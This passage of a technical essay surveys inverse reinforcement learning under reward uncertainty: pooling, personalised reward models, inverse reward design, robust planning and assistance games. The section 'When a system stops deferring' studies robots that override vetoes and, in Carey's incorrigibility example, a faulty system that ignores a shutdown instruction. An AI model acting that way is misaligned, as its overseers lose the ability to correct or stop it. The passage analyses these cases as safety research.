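| Opening a drawer | 94.1% | 66.4% |
| Locking a door | 57.6% | 52.0% |

MPG's result for locking a door has a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 32 points. In most of the tasks that Liu and Zhang examined further, MPG without the recordings of related tasks did about as well as the proximity term alone. With 200 target demonstrations, MPG no longer had a clear advantage over standard methods.

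The positions of the robot, the table and the objects varied between demonstration and test. This is useful evidence about ordinary variety, but no test included a rare event with a heavy penalty, and the demonstrators were programs. MPG also lacks one of the main attractions of IRL, a reusable reward. Its reward changes with the policy during training, and Liu and Zhang note that it cannot be reused to train a new policy from scratch.

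### Pulling one person's estimate towards the group

Other drivers may have met situations that this driver has not. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) used a hierarchical prior to learn from what people have in common while allowing for their differences. They assumed that each person has their own reward function, drawn from a distribution that describes the population. The observer estimates that distribution and the individual rewards together.

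*Multi-task Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a simple version. It fits weights θᵢ for each person or task i and adds a penalty

λ‖θᵢ − θ̄‖²

for distance from the average weights θ̄. This has the same effect as assuming that people's weights follow a normal distribution around the average.

Suppose drivers' penalties for passing close to a cyclist average 2, with a standard deviation of 1 between drivers. One driver was once knocked off a bicycle and has a penalty of 5. A single relevant choice allows an estimate with a standard error of 2, and the standard error halves each time the number of choices quadruples. The pooled estimate is

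w × (estimate from the driver's own choices) + (1 − w) × (group average)

w = 1 / (1 + standard error²)

where the first 1 in the denominator is the variance between drivers. If the driver's own choices point to 5 on average, the results are:

| Relevant choices observed | Weight on the driver's own data | Average pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 20% | 2.6 |
| 4 | 50% | 3.5 |
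| 16 | 80% | 4.4 |

Pooling greatly improves the estimate for a driver near the average. If the true penalty is 2.5, it reduces the typical error after one choice from 2 to about 0.6. For the driver with a penalty of 5, it raises that error from 2 to 2.4, and even after 16 choices the pooled estimate is worse than one based only on the driver's own choices. Pooling moves an estimate closest to the group average where the driver has made the fewest choices, so in rare situations the reward function inferred for an unusual driver is close to the group's. If nobody in the group has faced the situation, there is no group average to use.

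Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested their approach on simulated demonstrators with different rewards, each observed for 50 steps. The hierarchical model led to better policies than a model that assumed one common reward. Its advantage grew with the number of demonstrators, while the common-reward model slowly got worse.

An observer can also sort people into groups and pull the estimate of each person's preferences towards their group's average. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an early method required the number of groups to be known in advance, and Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim removed that requirement in 2012. Drivers who have been knocked off bicycles could then form a group, provided the observer has seen enough of them to tell them apart from other drivers.

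### Unusual users of language models

Developers of language models usually pool everyone's comparisons to train one reward model. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) likens this to assuming a single user with the population's average preferences. If 60% of people always prefer the shorter of two answers and 40% the longer, a single reward model can satisfy at most 60% of them. A model given each user's preference could satisfy everyone.

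Personalised reward models try to do this by adding information about the user, but they still learn from data that the majority dominates. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured how well such models predict the choices of people with common and uncommon preferences. The minority was the 15% of users with the least common preferences in one data set, Personal-LLM, and three types of user who each made up 5% of the total in the other, DSP.

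| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL, an earlier personalised model | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

On DSP, the first two models were less accurate for the minority than a coin toss (50%), because they mostly predicted the majority's choice and the minority wanted the opposite.

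Zhao and colleagues' remedy, PAFO, trains a specialist reward model for each group. It then trains a single model to match the score difference that the specialist for the user's group gives each comparison. The final model needs a user's history but no group label. The gap on Personal-LLM was still 16 points, and a specialist trained further on the minority alone reached 86.7% there, so the single model recovered only part of what the minority's data could support. PAFO also needs enough people in each group to train a specialist, so it can't handle a preference that only one user has.

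### An unbroken vase in a busy room

People's surroundings also contain evidence about what they want. If a room has been in use for years and a fragile vase in the middle is still whole, the people who live there have probably been walking around it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turn this idea into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. It observes only the present state s₀ and adds up the probabilities of every history τ that could have led there:

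p(s₀|θ) = Σ p(τ|θ), where the sum runs over all histories τ ending in s₀

The probabilities come from the maximum-causal-entropy model. The algorithm then looks for the reward weights θ that make the present state most likely, allowing for a prior on the weights.

Suppose there are two equally short ways across the room, and one goes over the vase. With β = 1, a person who doesn't mind breaking the vase takes each way half the time, so it survives ten crossings with probability 1 in 1,024. A person with a penalty of 3 for breaking it goes round 95% of the time, so it survives with probability 0.6. Finding the vase intact therefore multiplies the odds that the person has this penalty, rather than none, by about 600, even though nobody recorded the crossings.

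Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds where a robot's instructions left out something that a person, Alice, cared about. The robot learned to avoid breaking a vase or a toy train. It saw two apples in a basket and inferred that Alice wanted apples picked. In another task, it saw that a battery was missing and the train was running, and inferred that she wanted the train kept running. Two methods that only penalise change or irreversible effects failed on the apple task and the harder version of the battery task, because those tasks require the robot to change something.

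The algorithm failed with a vase that stood far from Alice's usual path. She would not have broken it whether or not she cared about it, so the algorithm inferred a near-zero penalty for breaking it, and the robot walked over it. When the algorithm treated Alice's starting point as unknown, it included histories in which she could have broken the vase, and the robot avoided it.

The algorithm also wrongly inferred that Alice didn't want batteries, because disliking batteries and wanting the train to run explain the missing one almost equally well. If it assumed that she had been in the room for much longer than she had, it concluded that two apples were a poor harvest and that she hardly cared about apples. Overestimating her time in the room did less harm to inferences about what to avoid. The algorithm also can't detect wants that the world satisfies without human effort, such as oxygen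 in the air.

These experiments relied on known dynamics and hand-picked features. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced both with learned models that simulate a person's actions backwards in time. Their algorithm could reproduce a particular skill of a simulated robot from a single state.

The present state gives only weak evidence about rare disasters, for the same reason as with the distant vase. Suppose careless driving causes a crash on 1 trip in 10,000 and careful driving almost never does. After 1,000 trips, a careless driver still has a 90% chance of having an undamaged car, so an undamaged car raises the odds that its owner is careful by a factor of only 1.1. The method works best for accidents that carelessness would by now have caused many times.

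### Instructions that mark which features matter

Language can separate features that always occur together in the recordings. In the school example, the sentence "slow down near schools" would point to the school and not the sign. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use a language model to turn such sentences into constraints on the reward. Given an instruction and a description of the situation, the language model marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant. Training then fits the demonstrations as usual and adds a penalty

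Σ |r(state with feature j altered) − r(state)|, where the sum runs over features j marked irrelevant

This discourages the reward from depending on those features, but strong evidence in the demonstrations can override a wrong mark. Deleting the features would make such errors impossible to correct, and deleting them did poorly in the tests when the language model supplied the marks.

Instructions can also be vague. If someone says "stay away" while guiding a robot arm, the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and infers what the person was avoiding. Its inferences were correct 76.4% of the time.

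The task was to hand over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. In simulation, a method that used the instruction but no marks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations for comparable results. On a real robot, compared with using no marks, the language model's marks reduced regret by 45% and perfect marks reduced it by 59%.

The two kinds of wrong mark have different consequences:

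| Instruction | Marked features that were in fact irrelevant | Relevant features left unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 21% | 0% |
| Ambiguous | 47% | 9% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by a language model | 30% | 12% |

Marking an irrelevant feature as relevant only leaves the existing ambiguity in place, but failing to mark a relevant one is more dangerous because training then pushes the reward not to depend on it. Clarification made these omissions slightly more common.

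An instruction may leave out what matters in rare situations. A driver who says "get me to work quickly" is thinking of an ordinary morning. If the language model follows the sentence literally, it marks travel time as relevant and ice as irrelevant, and the recordings contain no icy trips that could correct this. A good language model might add ice from general knowledge, but that knowledge would come from the model, not the driver.

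### Rewards written as code

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, have a language model write the whole reward function as a short program:

1. The language model receives some expert demonstrations and some random behaviour, and writes several candidate programs that should score the expert's states higher.
2. The method tests each program and returns the states it scored wrongly to the language model, which revises the code.
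3. The best programs survive to the next round.
4. In some tasks, a policy trains on the best program, and its behaviour provides new examples of what the reward should score low.

In a set of simulated mazes with objects and doors, eight demonstrations per task were enough for the programs to separate expert from random behaviour perfectly on new examples. Sapora and colleagues then trained agents on the rewards and compared the success rates with those of GAIL, an adversarial imitation method that received 2,000 demonstrations per task:

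| Task | True reward | Code from 8 demonstrations | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Open the matching door (new task) | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Place an object between two others (new task) | 9% | 9% | 1% |

Sapora and colleagues invented the last two tasks so that the language model could not have seen them in public code. Placing an object was too hard to be informative, since even the true reward rarely led to success. On the matching door, the written reward led to success less than half as often as the true one, which shows that perfectly separating recorded examples doesn't guarantee a good reward. One task can't show whether the language model's prior knowledge was less helpful there or the program was merely hard to learn from.

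People can read code, so a line that penalises passing a sign when it should penalise passing a school is easy to spot and correct, but a missing line is harder to notice. If the program has no line for ice, it assigns ice a reward of zero, and demonstrations on dry roads are all consistent with that. Neural networks work better than code for raw images.

### Judgements about situations nobody has demonstrated

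The most direct way to use a language model is to describe a situation to it and ask which outcome a person would prefer. Sapora and colleagues cite several earlier projects that trained rewards from such judgements. If this worked reliably, rare situations would no longer be a problem, since a language model can answer a question about a flooded underpass as quickly as one about a traffic jam.

Text can fill some gaps in driving data. Recordings of drivers passing parked cars can't show how much worse it is to pass close to a child, but any current language model has learned from text that it is much worse. A prior that penalises passing close to a child far more than passing close to a parked car is clearly better than one that treats them alike. Text may also contain more about emergencies than driving logs do, because people write more about accidents than about uneventful journeys.

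However, developers build language models from human data too. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe each word a language model chooses as an action in an MDP whose reward is missing, so developers have to infer the reward from what people write and prefer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also treats learning from example answers as an IRL problem. The limits of IRL therefore also apply to the language model that supplies the prior. Sun and van der Schaar note that a policy learned from a fixed data set can't explore behaviour that the data don't contain.

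A subject can be common in text even when particular situations are rare. There are many accounts of crashes, but perhaps none of a crash at this junction, on ice, with a cyclist alongside and a lorry behind. Developers may also have collected little feedback about such situations. Zhao and colleagues' results concern unusual people rather than unusual situations, but they show what can happen to a reward model when few comparisons bear on a preference. Like pooling, using a judgement about what people in general would want pulls the estimate of an unusual driver's preferences towards the average.

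Averaging more answers from the same language model doesn't remove the errors they share. Suppose each estimate of a penalty has two errors, one that varies with the wording of the question and one common to all the model's answers, both with a standard deviation of 3. Averaging the answers to 100 differently worded questions reduces the first to 0.3 but leaves the second at 3. A second language model helps only if its errors differ, and models trained on similar text and feedback may share errors. In an earlier test, all five reward models preferred confident wrong answers to hesitant ones. If many cars rely on the same model, they will all make the same mistake in the same situation.

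Neither *Masked IRL* nor *GRACE* tested a rare or dangerous event, so their good results don't show whether the methods would work in one. They also used older language models, such as GPT-4o, and today's models would probably mark features and write programs more accurately. Greater ability helps with reasoning about an unfamiliar situation, but it doesn't reveal how much a particular driver would give up to avoid it.

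An observer can use the language model to propose situations that nobody recorded, such as the flooded underpass, and ask the driver what they would want in each. This uses the model's broad knowledge without relying on it to predict the driver's preferences, although people may not know how they would act.

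## Acting safely while the reward is uncertain

Several reward functions may still fit after the observer has used every demonstration, answer and piece of background knowledge, and a planner has to act anyway. On an icy evening, when half of all trips home end in a crash, reward A favours waiting at the office and reward B favours driving. If the planner considers A and B equally likely, its choice depends on the rule it follows:

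| | Driving | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward if A is true | 0 | 0.5 | Waiting |
| Reward if B is true | 1.47 | 0.5 | Driving |
| Average reward | 0.735 | 0.5 | Driving |
| Worst reward | 0 | 0.5 | Waiting |
| Largest regret | 0.5 | 0.97 | Driving |

The planner can also ask the driver first. If the answer reveals the true reward, the planner waits under A and drives under B, for an average of 0.985. Asking therefore raises the average by up to 0.25 compared with driving straight away, minus any loss from the delay.

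Candidates more plausible than B cause the same difficulty. Suppose the alternative to A is the earlier reward of −10 for crashing and 1.09 for arriving, and the chance of a crash is 10%. Driving is worth 0.8 under A and about −0.02 under the alternative. The average, 0.39, is below the 0.5 for waiting, so this time the average rule also favours waiting. Asking is worth up to 0.15 more than waiting.

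### Why the scale of each reward matters

Halving every number in B reverses two of these results. Driving then averages 0.37 and waiting averages 0.375, and the largest regret from waiting falls to 0.485, so waiting is the better choice under both the average rule and the regret rule. We can tell which scale is right only from the choices of a noisy driver with a known β.

Another weakness of the worst-case rule is that adding a constant to every reward in A can change the rule's choice, even though this doesn't change what the driver wants. Adding 1, for example, raises A's values to 1 for driving and 1.5 for waiting. The worst reward for driving is now 1 and the worst for waiting is still 0.5, so the rule switches to driving. Such constants don't affect the choice under the average and regret rules.

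### Bounding the loss under likely rewards

A pure worst-case rule gives a far-fetched reward as much influence as a likely one. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the probabilities from Bayesian IRL instead. To check a policy before anyone relies on it, their method works as follows:

1. Draw many reward functions from the posterior.
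2. Calculate the policy's regret under each one.
3. Sort the regrets and report one near the top of the list.

With 1,000 independent draws, the 950th smallest regret estimates the level that regret stays below with 95% probability. Reporting the 961st instead allows for sampling error and gives 95% confidence that the reported figure is at least as high as the true level. A hospital robot learning to lift patients could keep requesting demonstrations until this figure is acceptably low. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses bounds of this kind to determine when a robot has received enough demonstrations.

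In a grid world and a driving simulator, the bound was tighter and more accurate than one based on the largest difference in feature totals. It also needed several orders of magnitude fewer demonstrations than earlier high-confidence bounds. Brown and Niekum require the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1 so that regret doesn't grow with the units of reward. This scale is a convention, so the size of the regret doesn't measure how serious the loss would be in practice.

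The bound is also reliable only if the posterior is accurate. If an observer with the wrong behavioural model watches the commuter who overestimates traffic jams, the estimated regret of recommending the slower road shrinks towards zero, while the true regret stays at 2 minutes a trip.

A 95% bound also does not depend on how large the regret is in the remaining 5% of cases. Suppose the posterior gives 96% probability to B and 4% to a reward function with −1,000 for crashing and a reward for arriving that fits behaviour on ordinary evenings. The 95% bound on the regret of driving on ice is then zero, although there is a 4% chance that driving loses about 495.

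Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, therefore use conditional value at risk, the average over the worst few per cent of the posterior. For driving on ice in this example, the average over the worst 5% is −395. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy that maximises

λ × average reward + (1 − λ) × average reward in the worst few per cent

where the user sets λ between 0 and 1. When A and B are equally likely, the worst 5% all falls under A, so driving scores 0.735λ and waiting scores 0.5. The planner drives only if λ is above 0.68.

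BROIL had a higher average return and was more robust than earlier methods that considered only the average or only the risk. For finite MDPs, linear programming can find the best policy efficiently, and *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to continuous states and actions. But λ, which sets the balance between average return and risk, can't be learned from the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues want it to depend on the application, since mistakes are more acceptable in a robot vacuum cleaner than in a car. They also warn that considering only unlikely disasters can make a system absurdly cautious. For example, a car might never merge onto a busy highway.

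### A written reward as evidence about familiar situations

A programmer who writes a reward function by hand also leaves gaps. Suppose the programmer is thinking only of dry roads and gives a route planner a reward of −1 per minute. A planner that takes this reward literally will choose 10 minutes of ice over 25 minutes of dry road. But any penalty for ice would have produced the same routes on dry roads, so leaving it out is no evidence that the programmer considers ice harmless.

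Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turn this reasoning into a rule for inference:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in the training environment)

Here the true reward is what a robot would earn on average by following the written reward in the situations the designer had in mind, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. One approximation is to simulate the robot in the training environment, treat the result as β demonstrations, and apply maximum-entropy IRL. The robot then samples rewards from the posterior and plans for the worst of them. If the penalty for ice could be anything up to 10 per minute, the robot takes the dry road.

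The experiment used a grid world whose designer had thought about dirt, grass and a target, but not lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. A robot that followed the written reward literally could walk through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design reliably avoided it when it had a separate detector for each terrain. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. Inverse reward design still steered it away from lava when the written reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. All methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

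The same rule helps with features that occur together. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training but different readings for lava, and the robot went to the target where the readings matched. A planner trained on the driver's behaviour near schools would slow down for either a school without a sign or a sign without a school. If the sign is irrelevant, each slowdown for a sign alone lowers the reward by 0.5.

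Worst-case planning depends on the zero point of each reward, so the researchers had to choose a reference. This choice in effect determines what the robot does when in doubt. If waiting counts as zero under every candidate reward, the robot waits unless another action is better under all of them. Setting the robot's starting position to zero makes it stay put when it is very uncertain. In their tests, the average behaviour in training worked best as the reference, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

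A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also misses good things, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea using the same inference rule. The method also fails if no candidate reward is close to the true one. For example, if the robot describes terrain by its red, green and blue values, a weighted sum of the three probably can't express what the designer wants.

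### Letting the person decide

In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and both receive the person's true reward, but only the person knows what it is. Sharing the reward gives the machine a reason to learn it and the person a reason to teach it, so neither aim has to be programmed separately. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced the idea as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in a paper of the same name. They proved that the machine can act optimally using only the current state and its current probabilities for the possible rewards.

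In one example, a person first makes two items, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. If the person makes two staples, they earn 1.02, but the robot concludes that staples are clearly better and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, they earn only 1, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. An ordinary IRL method would wrongly infer from this choice that the person is completely indifferent.

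In simulated navigation with 500 random reward functions, demonstrations chosen to teach led to lower regret than demonstrations by an expert who simply collected reward. However, the simulated teacher knew how the robot learned, and real drivers and cars can't agree on a strategy beforehand. Exact solutions were hard to compute until Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the person be rational.

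The machine is cautious because it has the chance to ask about the reward, not just because it is uncertain. Once it can learn nothing more, its best policy is to maximise the average of the remaining rewards, so if A and B are equally likely and there is nobody to ask, it drives on ice.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, calculate what that chance is worth. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person veto it. Let U be the value of the action minus the value of switching off. If the person always decides correctly, deferring is better than the robot's best alternative by

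the smaller of E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U. On the icy evening, U is −0.5 under A and 0.97 under B, which gives the 0.25 from before.

People also make mistakes when they answer. With β = 1, the driver would veto the trip 62% of the time under A and 27% under B, and deferring is worth only 0.02 more than driving without asking. For a tired driver with β = 0.5, deferring is worth 0.04 less than driving without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch.

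### When a system stops deferring

A car could also treat the veto as advice. If the driver has β = 0.5, a veto raises the probability of A only to 60%. The expected reward for driving is still 0.09 higher than for waiting, so the car drives anyway. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that disobeying some orders in this way earns more reward than following every order when the person isn't perfectly rational. The proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is right.

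*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when the system's model of the reward is wrong. A safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. In one system out of ten, a programming error has turned the minus into a plus, so the system values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the person does can make the faulty system prefer the safe action, and it ignores an instruction to shut down. The true loss of 50 occurs in 5% of cases and lowers the average by 2.5, which is more than the combined gains from all the other cases.

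If the system is programmed to obey the shutdown instruction, a positive average is possible again, unless the faulty system can avoid the place where the instruction applies. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on something like one small, verified component, not on the entire reward model being error-free.

More uncertainty about the reward would help, but only if it covers the features that matter for safety. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the person is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. But a car can consider thousands of possible rewards and still ignore a person's veto if all of those rewards treat ice as harmless.

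Milli and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations. Robots whose models lacked features the person cared about obeyed too rarely, and sometimes did worse than robots that followed every order. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than they needed to, but eventually learned the right reward. Including too many features is therefore safer than including too few.

The paper also proposes a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether a reward estimated from each order alone would recommend the action ordered. If the model has all the relevant features, the two nearly always match. If they often differ, the robot keeps obeying. The test improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. But if all ten orders are given on dry roads, the test can't detect that the model has no feature for ice.

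### An assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistance game in Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The reward increases by 1 for each correct block and decreases by 1 for each wrong one.

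A standard reinforcement learning method failed, because most early attempts to help were wrong and the assistant learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. One neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search algorithm uses both predictions to plan. The researchers compared it with an assistant that had learned by imitating people, using a simulated builder and houses absent from training:

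| Assistant | Blocks the builder placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Imitation of a human assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. Players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. If a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the others.

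The choice of behavioural model also affected how good the assistants were. After ten minutes of building alone, people had finished 80% of a house. A model close to Boltzmann-rational had finished 99% but predicted people's individual actions badly. A model that only imitated people had finished 41%, because its small errors accumulated. A combination of imitation and planning reached 75%, predicted actions almost as well as pure imitation, and generally produced the best assistants.

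These results show that a machine can solve a large assistance game and that the solution helps real people. The experiments didn't test dangerous situations, since a wrong block lowers the reward by 1 and anyone can remove it. The true goal was also always a house from the same collection as the training examples, so the assistant never faced a goal outside the set it had learned to consider. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a similar game for language models, in which the assistant would have to discover a hidden task over a whole conversation and would have a reason to ask clarifying questions.

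### The average of all rewards that fit

A planner that can't ask which candidate reward is correct, and has no reason to prefer one, could average them. The feasible reward set contains every reward that fits the behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) averages all the rewards in a bounded part of this set. Planning with this average, called the reward centroid, minimises average regret over that part of the set. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret is generally much harder to compute.

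The average depends on which bounded part the observer chooses. Limiting every reward to between −1 and 1 looks neutral, but Lazzati and Metelli prove that it can make some policies more likely than others before anyone has observed the demonstrator. They instead limit the value of each state and how far each action can fall short of the best, which gives every relevant policy equal weight. The centroids then have simple formulas:

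- For an optimal demonstrator, the reward is 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for the alternatives in every state the demonstrator visits.
- For a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator, the reward is log π(a|s).

Both are known as rewards that only copy the demonstrator's behaviour. If the behavioural model is right, planning with them gives a policy that is optimal for the true reward in the original environment. If the environment changes, the guarantee covers only average regret over the chosen set. For example, if a driver drives home on 62% of ordinary evenings, the centroid reward is −0.48 for driving and −0.96 for waiting. A planner that treats driving on ice as the same action will therefore choose to drive on ice.

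Lazzati and Metelli found the same tendency in simulations. When they reversed the direction of every movement command in a small grid world, the planner still tried to repeat the recorded commands in the states the expert had visited, even though the opposite commands would have reproduced the expert's movements.

An observer can estimate the centroid from demonstrations alone, without knowing where actions lead. But if the demonstrator visits 100 states, and the rarest occurs on 1 trip in 10,000, the observer needs up to about 76,000 trips to recover the centroid for an optimal demonstrator exactly with 95% confidence.

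### Staying close to what the demonstrator did

A planner can also assume that anything far from the recorded behaviour is bad. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to the value function. Among the value functions that roughly satisfy Bellman's equations on the data, the method favours one that rates the new policy below the recorded behaviour. It then chooses the policy that does best under that pessimistic estimate.

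Pessimistic learning is mainly meant to save computation and practice. Suppose an expert turns left at 20 junctions in a row. An ordinary learner may have to search about a million routes to discover that all but the expert's earn no reward, while a pessimistic learner gives every right turn a low value from the start. In simulated robot tasks, the method matched the expert with significantly less practice than earlier methods. The learner still tries out its policy in the environment between updates. This teaches it to recover from small mistakes but would be dangerous on a real icy road.

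Pessimism, which gives every unfamiliar action a low value, would keep a car out of the flooded underpass that careful drivers avoid. It would also keep the car off a new and better road until practice or a demonstration showed that the road was safe. If the car ends up in the water anyway, giving every unfamiliar action a low value doesn't help it choose what to do next.

### Emergencies without a safe default

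Waiting at the office is a safe default only because the trip hasn't started. On a highway, stopping may be the most dangerous choice, and if a collision is half a second away, there isn't time to ask a driver who needs a second to answer.

Suppose the car must either brake or swerve. One candidate reward gives −5 for braking and −50 for swerving, and an equally likely one gives the reverse. Both actions have the same average reward, worst reward and largest regret, so the planner can't use any of these to choose between them.

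The planner can do more before the emergency. If such a choice arises on 2% of the trips past a row of parked cars, the average loss is 27.5 × 0.02 = 0.55 per trip. Slowing down, at a loss of 0.5, is therefore worthwhile if it prevents the emergency, even though it is unclear which outcome the driver considers worse. Brown and colleagues similarly recommend that a car that detects an unfamiliar object ahead slow down or change lanes while it can still do so safely.
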